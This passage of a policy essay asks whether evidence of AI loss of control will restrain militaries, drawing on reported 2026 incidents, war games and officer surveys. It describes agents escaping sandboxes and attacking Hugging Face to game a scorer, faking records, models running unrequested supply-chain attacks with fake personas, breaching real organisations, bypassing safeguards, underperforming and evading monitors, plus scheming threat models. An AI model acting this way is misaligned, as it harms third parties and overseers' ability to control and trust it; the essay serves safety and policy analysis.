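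The argument is most persuasive when the rival will race whatever happens and is more reckless, and least persuasive when the rival is racing mainly out of fear of the leader. Outsiders cannot easily tell these cases apart, and a government that wants to race will be tempted to assume the first.

### Leaders who dismiss the danger

This argument assumes that leaders take the risk seriously. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) raise the problem of leaders who dismiss it, and the worked example suggests how much one such leader could matter. Unless C is above 24, a leader who puts the chance of failure at 0.02 will race against a rival who pauses. For a leader who puts it at 0.2, the threshold is 1.5. No plausible inspection scheme would make the dismissive leader want to stop, because that leader still faces a prisoner's dilemma, while the more cautious rival faces a trust dilemma.

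A cautious government then has to judge whether its rival would ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, even two rational rivals end up in disaster if they suspect strongly enough that the other side never will. So a government that publicly dismisses the danger, perhaps to reassure its voters or industry, could cause a race that neither side wanted, even if its officials privately accept the evidence.

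## Tests and incidents: do AI systems stay under their owners' control?

In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of several outside organisations without authorisation, though their assigned tasks had nothing to do with those organisations. This is good evidence for a modest version of the first step in the argument from gas to AI, that control of advanced systems sometimes fails, and not only in experiments designed to make it fail. The systems were newer than those in the studies that Uuk and colleagues graded, and the victims were real. The case for expecting a permanent loss of control is still mostly theoretical. Most of the known episodes happened in tests with the usual safeguards off, and they did limited damage. They also showed how good these systems have become at breaking into networks, a skill that armed forces want.

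### Attacks nobody asked for

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models, published a test of GPT-6 Astra, a new model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The institute gave the model a security exercise with a defined scope, inside a simulation that touched no live systems. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on software outside the exercise's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented people to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

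AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

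AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model also started from a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have led it to try a less conventional approach. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently once it detects signs of a simulation. It might attack because nothing seems real, or hold back because somebody is probably watching. AISI therefore says only that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and gives no estimate of how often.

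The 29.2 per cent also depends on both willingness and skill, because a run counted only if the model completed the attack. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it lacked the skill to finish. But AISI also found that Astra did more of the things that take less skill, such as creating a fake account, so greater willingness is probably part of the explanation.

Milder rule-breaking is common. AISI (2026) reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber skills. It defines cheating as any prohibited or out-of-scope action a model takes to reach its goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

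OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), by contrast, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The company ran both models through simulated versions of coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read private messages, and in another it altered a script to get around a safeguard on a live product.

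Both results could be right, because a model seldom has a reason to break a rule in ordinary coding but constantly has one in a very hard security exercise. Astra's measured rate of exceeding its authority was one in 1,600 or nearly three in ten, depending on the task, and neither test involved military work.

In September, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in those tests. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is more persuasive than a statement of concern, but outsiders can learn little from the decision about how often the model strayed or how far.

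### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the other agents and the internet. Some of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. It was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work. They estimate that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. These agents sent more than 70,000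 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code in 41 places on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator powers over part of Hugging Face's system.

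The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible by the permitted route. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and within hours some had worked out the answers that would earn a pass. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer, without the attack.

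None of this looks like hostility or a plan to seize power, which is somewhat reassuring. But the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and over 90 per cent of those active on the message board at the time joined in anyway. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. Agents had faked entries in about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators examined. All the faking the investigators found was small in scale, and wherever agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

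#### How OpenAI missed it

Agents had been leaving each other messages on the shared service since May. On 27 June a monitoring alarm led OpenAI's staff to a test in which agents were doing this, and the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken it over. They shut it down, closed the holes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages and had reached the internet.

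OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

This was a loss of control even on a strict reading of "in time", because the agents did the damage before their owner knew about it. It was presumably only a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues use, since nothing suggests that the damage cost anywhere near $1.4 billion.

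The investigators had about 1,300 records to read, many of them very large, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. An army running thousands of agents at once would have the same difficulty working out what the agents had done.

### Real targets mistaken for simulated ones

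On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. A later search found a fourth case, from January. In all four cases the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of software for Python, a programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it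 concluded that they were real.

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It has since withdrawn that reading and concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. Its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points and altered what the model saw. Stronger hints that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most replays.

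People who test AI usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. In this case, models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse. Armies would have to worry about both problems, because they train in simulations and would want their AI systems to do the same.

Anthropic also simulated the incidents to see whether newer models would do the same. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what their figure means for real targets.

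Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Pre-release testing had also missed the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. That behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic has rated the misalignment risk of a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, as "low". The company knows its models better than any outsider does, and the improvement in its replicas gives the rating some support. But the rating is only as reliable as Anthropic's tests, which had recently missed the behaviour that mattered most.

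#### The institute's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models, again with the companies' filters off. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to approve it. That person spotted the code and refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

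The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within an hour. The activity had begun three days earlier.

Agents misbehaved in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth, while Sol did so in one of 35. Even these figures are poor estimates of a failure rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that mistake.

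The agents' instructions could have been clearer. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but AISI concedes that it never told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet for anything beyond downloading tools. AISI also cannot say whether or when the main agent understood that its actions were real.

### Governments and everyday use

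In late September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The victim this time was an allied government, which may matter more to defence officials than the harm done. If a military system attacked a friendly country, or a hostile one during a crisis, the diplomatic damage could be far greater than the harm from the files it opened.

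On 9 October, Anthropic reported incidents in which Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data they were not supposed to have, according to Eurasia Review. Several of the cases came from regular use of agents rather than from tests, which makes them harder to blame on artificial conditions. Anthropic said the incidents had done little harm, and conceded that training a model to behave well "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own."

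A larger attack followed in Britain at the end of November, when online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, went down for days. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* calls it an "AI-powered hack". But on the fifth day of the disruption, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that the government had not said who was responsible. If criminals or a foreign state used AI to carry out the attack, the AI did what its users wanted. The attack would be evidence of loss of control only if investigators found that nobody had directed it.

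### Danger and power in the same event

The attack on Hugging Face both impressed and alarmed people in the industry. One person quoted by Axios found it "quite mind-blowing" that it had all happened autonomously. The head of the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangerous abilities told his staff to remember the moment as the first true AI safety incident. A military reader could easily have both reactions, because the agents had ignored the limits on their task but had also broken into a technology company without human help, dividing the work among hundreds of copies of themselves.

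An AI incident can reveal an ability that the owner didn't know about, whereas nobody learned anything new about what phosgene could do to an enemy when the gas blew back at Hulluch. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached goals that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, and OpenAI learned this only because it lost control of them.

An incident can therefore lower trust in a system and raise its military utility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cyber unit thinks an agent has a 20 per cent chance of getting into an enemy network and a 1 per cent chance of attacking something it shouldn't. After an incident, the unit revises these figures to 60 and 10 per cent. If a success counts as 1 and a stray attack as −3, the agent's expected value rises from 0.17 to 0.30, although the estimated chance of a stray attack has grown tenfold.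 The value falls only if a stray attack does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a success does good. A stray attack in a minor cyber campaign might well do less harm than that, while one near nuclear command systems would do vastly more. The effect of an incident also depends on the officer's job. A logistics officer has no use for an agent that can break into networks, so the incident gives that officer only a reason to trust it less.

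Tests in which models stay within their instructions make AI more attractive to militaries. In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built to resist attack, with no planted way in. The institute had spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, the model with the 29.2 per cent rate of unrequested attacks, also succeeded in every run it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made far fewer of those attacks, failed every time.

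The network was in some ways easier to attack than a real one, because it had no human defenders, its software lacked recent security updates, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still called the result a significant step up.

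Developers stress that nobody sells these models in the configurations used for testing. That should reassure civilian customers more than military ones. A military cyber unit would probably want the filters off, and it would set its agents hard targets and let them work for days. Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but military cyber units do attack networks, so in this respect the tests resemble military use more than civilian use.

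### Why contained failures may invite repair

Investigators found a practical fault behind each of the summer's incidents: someone had left an internet connection open, set an impossible task, or failed to watch the agents as they worked. These faults look fixable, and the owners began fixing them. AISI tightened its controls on internet access and started building monitors that can block an action as it happens. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" in a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, and it paused its largest training run. It restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It released GPT-6.2 less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

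A defence ministry watching this would see an engineering problem with a schedule for fixing it, and could plan to buy the repaired version. Tan's claim that smaller disasters do not deter supports the same conclusion for a different reason.

Some evidence suggests that fixes work. Anthropic's newer models did much better in its replica, and in Anthropic's tests its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

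OpenAI's fix of 5 and 6 July lasted about two days before agents got around it. Another kind of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tried it on the records, because the model's reasoning kept describing everything as simulated and the monitor accepted this too. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Developers may therefore find it harder to check their fixes on each new model.

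The op-ed in Eurasia Review suggests how an armed force could test a repair before relying on it. Evaluators would include tasks that a system could finish only by exceeding its permissions, and would fail any system that finished them. They would also withdraw a system's authority halfway through a mission and check, using records the system cannot alter, that every process it had started stopped. The models in the summer's incidents would very likely have failed the first test. A system that passed both would be more trustworthy in the situations the evaluators had thought of.

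### What a clean record would show

People discovered these incidents because the systems eventually misbehaved visibly. The catastrophe that most worries some researchers might begin without any visible misbehavior. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race could end with humanity losing control of its future to agents far more intelligent than people. If such a system had its own goals and could work out that its developers would retrain it if they noticed, it would do best to behave well until nobody could stop it, so tests would not distinguish it from a safe system.

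A clean record would then provide very little reassurance. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a system is hiding its goals. If a system hiding its goals would certainly pass every test, a perfect score leaves the estimate at 5 per cent. If it had a 20 per cent chance of being exposed by the tests, a perfect score lowers the estimate only to about 4 per cent. Gas, by contrast, could not hide its danger until a better moment, so each release on a poor wind gave the army that used it another chance to see the risk.

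None of the 2026 incidents is an example of this. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign of coordination between agents, goals beyond the assigned task or attempts to evade oversight. The Hugging Face agents did coordinate on a large scale and tamper with records, but they did so to pass a test. These systems acted recklessly, and a patient one would have left fewer traces. The incidents are therefore little evidence for or against the worst case being likely, and repairing the faults behind them would not rule it out.

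AI models already have some of the abilities that concealment would require. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection. When OpenAI told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes got past the internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that it largely had to ask for this behaviour. The tests therefore don't establish whether any model would choose to hide its abilities.

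A fair objection to this argument is that if good behaviour cannot count against the danger, no ordinary test could show that a system is safe. Evidence from inside the system might help, since researchers can partly read a model's internal activity as well as what it writes. Anthropic tried this on the Mythos 5 records. The results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it, which is far short of an inspection that a defence ministry could rely on.

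## Exercises, games and surveys with officers and officials

The argument from gas to AI works only if militaries believe that advanced AI may escape control and value it less as a result. Researchers have put related questions to officials in role-playing exercises and to officers in surveys. The results are limited and, on the whole, count against the argument. Officials who learned in an exercise that AI agents had escaped wanted shutdown switches, a line of communication with Beijing and better AI of their own. American officers trust AI less when it is inaccurate or unsupervised, but the surveys asked them about AI that might do a job badly, not AI that might act against its owners.

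### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has run a series of "Day After" exercises, in which players advise the president during an imagined AI crisis. Girven, a RAND researcher, reported 52 runs across nine scenarios. In the most relevant scenario, AI systems act outside anyone's control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of that scenario that began in spring 2025.

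Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president on security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts at RAND or other research organisations. Several military officials took part, though most of the serving officials were civilians. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had 11 analysts and one official. The results cover all four groups together, so they don't show whether the officials chose differently from the analysts.

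In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

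The players' first reaction depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought they could not do both. A real loss of control could therefore bring two countries closer to war if one wrongly blamed the other in the first few days.

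Once all four groups knew that the agents were acting alone, they wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought a back channel set up in advance would help. All four also wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but found that the government had little ability to do so. In every group, some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against such attacks, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly during the crisis.

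Smith and colleagues record no proposal to give up advanced AI or to stop the armed forces from using it. This is limited evidence that officials would keep using it, because RAND designed the exercise to find out what information, capabilities and plans they would want in a crisis, and such questions tend to produce lists of things to acquire. By the second turn, giving up advanced AI would also have been too late to remove the agents. The scenario doesn't say who owned them, so the players had no particular developer or weapon to stop trusting. A general whose own logistics agent had ignored an order to stop would have a more specific reason to reconsider using it.

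The exercise shows what people close to government think of first once they accept that the danger is real. It doesn't test whether officials believe in the danger, because the organisers told them it had happened. The players wanted to work with China, which fits the logic of shared harm, since the agents threatened both countries. But fighting a runaway system together is a much smaller commitment than agreeing not to build the next one, and the players also asked for ways to deter China and others from exploiting American weakness.

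### The race games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies competing over the technology. The game begins while the systems are still under development, whereas the RAND players started after control had failed. The paper draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

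In almost all of the games, players could delay deploying a system because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. Players also made agreements to limit the race and then broke them. When one bloc pulled ahead, the bloc behind often turned to military conflict, one of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman derive theoretically.

These results are more direct evidence about restraint than RAND's, because the players had a chance to hold back before the disaster and chose not to. People who agree to spend hours on a game about dangerous AI are probably more worried about it than the average officer, which makes their choices more striking. But the game also encourages recklessness, because players suffer no real harm if they lose control of an imaginary superintelligence, and a team that delays may feel that it is giving up its chance to play.

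The 43 games also provide less evidence than one might expect from so many games, because they share a set of rules written by people with views about how a race would unfold. The paper relies on facilitators' observations rather than a controlled comparison, and its breakdown of the players lists no group from defence. The games can show how easily a competitive setting leads educated people to race, but not how a general staff would behave.

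### What American officers trust

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, has done the most relevant survey work. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The United States draws its future generals and admirals from these colleges' students. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports the results.

Each officer read nine versions of a story about an imaginary war against an enemy of similar strength, in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. The versions varied at random in nine features of the technology, including its precision, its purpose, how much people supervised it, how many civilians died, how many American soldiers it saved and which other country had it. After each version the officers rated their trust from one to five, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features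 varied at random, he could estimate each one's separate effect on trust.

| Change in the technology described | Average change in trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of the fewest | −0.31 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
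| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| A rival also has the technology | No clear effect |

The officers were mildly wary of full autonomy. Their average trust was 0.68 for systems under shared control and 0.59 for fully autonomous systems. On the original scale, these scores are about 3.7 and 3.4, both on the trusting side of the midpoint. The number of civilian deaths mattered more than three times as much as the level of autonomy. Some officers felt more strongly. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI would be a big part of the future and that the two had to be balanced.

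The officers trusted AI more when it was regulated, so rules might make them more willing to use it rather than encourage restraint. American regulation raised their trust almost exactly as much as international regulation, so there is no sign that they wanted a treaty in particular.

Lushenko applies his findings to decisions at the highest level, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the survey question described an Army technology in a war already under way. The sample is also small. In *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute essay on the same survey, he describes it as a convenience sample of nearly a hundred officers that does not represent the American armed forces.

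A month later he gave the survey to nearly 500 students in the programme that trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. If they keep that attitude as they are promoted, the armed forces may become more comfortable with AI as the older officers retire. But the students had never commanded anyone in a war, and experience could easily make them more cautious.

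### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Unlike a survey, an experiment can record whether people follow a machine's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target in an imaginary military task. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Accepting bad advice from the algorithm is called *automation bias*, and rejecting good advice from it is called *algorithm aversion*.

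The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that experiment, people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it, and those who knew a lot neither distrusted it nor deferred to it excessively.

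Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. They suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may be responsible, but accept that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets were at an American academy and took part in May 2025, while the public sample covered nine countries and answered earlier, when AI was less familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the study, and those who did earned a little course credit.

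The finding matters because distrusting a system is not always safer than trusting it. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. An officer who knows such cases could reasonably resist any general campaign to make soldiers trust AI less.

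However, well-judged trust gives only limited protection against a loss of control. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users learn to stop checking a system that performs well for months, and a passive loss of control could begin this way.

### Unreliable, or acting against its owner

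An officer who says in a survey that he distrusts AI could mean two things. He may think the system is bad at its task, as when a targeting program mistakes a bus for a tank, or that it could pursue something its owner never authorised, as when an agent identifies every target correctly but carries on after being ordered to stop. Better accuracy would address the first worry, but the second can remain however accurate the system becomes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was both highly skilled and prone to exceed its scope in security tests.

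Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition suits most equipment, but it mainly covers the first worry, about reliability. None of his nine features involved a system that disobeyed. The stories also varied how many American soldiers the technology saved but never how many it killed, so they did not test reactions to a weapon that harms the side using it. The algorithm in Kahn and colleagues' study could only be right or wrong about a target.

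The officers' reaction to full autonomy is the closest thing to a question about loss of control, but their comments suggest several motives for it. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", which is a concern about blame and mistakes. Another thought AI should never have the final say on whether to go ahead. An officer could give either answer without having considered that a weapon might work around its orders.

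These surveys cannot show whether officers believe the evidence from the summer of 2026, because the researchers did not ask about that kind of danger and collected the answers before the incidents happened. Researchers could test this directly by asking about the two worries separately. They might give half the officers an account of the attack on Hugging Face, then have all of them divide a budget between AI and other weapons. The results could also show whether the account made some officers want the technology more, which the arithmetic for the invented cyber unit suggests is possible.

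### From an officer's opinion to a ministry's purchase

Officers' opinions can decide a weapon's fate, as Brown argued of gas. But indifference to gas grew over two decades when hardly anyone wanted it, whereas today's officers are being ordered to adopt AI. Lushenko acknowledges that they may have no choice about adopting it, though their seniority gives them some say in how they develop and train with it.

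Lushenko (2023) also argues in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve such technologies even when they do not trust them, which he calls a serious problem. If he is right, the argument from gas to AI can fail even after the evidence has persuaded officers not to trust AI, because their approval depends on something other than trust.

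Drones offer a precedent. In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that the soldiers who direct air strikes preferred aircraft with a pilot aboard when ground troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. The United States kept buying and flying drones, and the respondents had no authority to stop it.

Lushenko treats low trust mostly as an obstacle to modernisation. To increase officers' trust in AI, he recommends more testing, along with doctrine and policies that match what they expect of it. A ministry that followed this advice would respond to its officers' doubts by improving the AI. By contrast, Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on national AI strategy, that the value of AI depends on how much benefit remains after losses from accidents and misuse. Militaries would have to make this calculation before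 they lowered their estimate of AI's utility. However, Jackson is an analyst proposing it to governments, and his paper is not evidence that any armed force does it.

Rivals may affect weapons purchases more than they affect trust in the weapons. The officers in Lushenko's study trusted the technology about equally whether China, Russia or an ally also had it. One felt less confident when China had it, reasoning that China might also have developed countermeasures. But people can want a weapon more because an enemy is building one, even if they trust it no more than before.

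Americans are more likely to support developing AI weapons if another country is doing so. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup asked 3,128 adults in spring 2025 whether the United States should develop AI weapons for use in war, and 39 per cent were in favour while 48 per cent were against. Support rose to 53 per cent when the question supposed that another country was developing them. The respondents were civilians answering a question about AI weapons in general, and Gallup did not ask what they would want if American or rival weapons might escape control.

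## What armed forces and governments have said and done

The United States has responded to the danger of losing control of military AI mainly with testing and human approval, while buying more of it. Chinese officials write more about keeping weapons controllable, but their army, like the American military, wants AI for its speed. By December 2026 neither government had offered to give up advanced military AI, but they had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans involved in major military action.

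Armies' purchases and bans are better evidence than officers' survey answers, since a ministry that thinks less of a weapon should eventually buy less of it. But this evidence is incomplete, because armed forces keep many decisions secret and officials choose their public words with rivals, voters and suppliers in mind. If an army quietly stopped using some kind of AI agent, outsiders might not be able to tell.

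### The Patriot after 2003

The US Army has already had to decide what to do about an automated weapon that killed its own side, after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in Iraq in 2003. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that crews had mostly run the system on automatic and had been trained to trust its software. The army had prepared them for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

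Two fatal mistakes in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000. The rate among aircraft that came within range must have been higher, but it was probably still low enough for ordinary testing to miss. To be 95 per cent sure that a failure rate is below one in 20,000, a tester would need about 60,000 independent trials without a mistake, which is more than anyone runs on a missile battery outside a simulation.

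The task force recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. It also wanted better ways to identify friendly aircraft and to link the batteries with the rest of the air defences. The army kept the Patriot and tried to fix it. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, argued in a 2017 paper for CNAS that crews were still not getting the training they needed to supervise so much automation.

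The army was never likely to give up the Patriot, because forces under missile attack have only seconds to respond and need automation to do it. The deaths led the army to change how it used automation, but it did not want less of it. More than a dozen countries have bought the system.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. One of its purposes is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The main worry is an *unintended engagement*, in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commanders did not mean to attack. The directive's definition of failure includes human error, software faults, jamming, enemy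 hacking and situations that nobody anticipated.

Before the armed forces field such a weapon, testers must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

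Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon falls under specific exemptions, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent. An official quoted by Breaking Defense in 2023 said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

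Defensive systems like the Patriot, which protect bases and ships under an operator's supervision, are exempt from the senior review but must still pass the tests. More importantly, the directive is the Pentagon's best-known safeguard against AI exceeding its orders, but it does not apply to cyber capabilities. It would not have covered a military version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which are some of the best evidence that AI can exceed its orders.

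Software that helps choose targets is another difficulty. A missile may count as only semi-autonomous if a person chose its target, even if software found the target, ranked it first and gave that person a few seconds to agree. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

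#### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One aim of the update, as quoted by Senator Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

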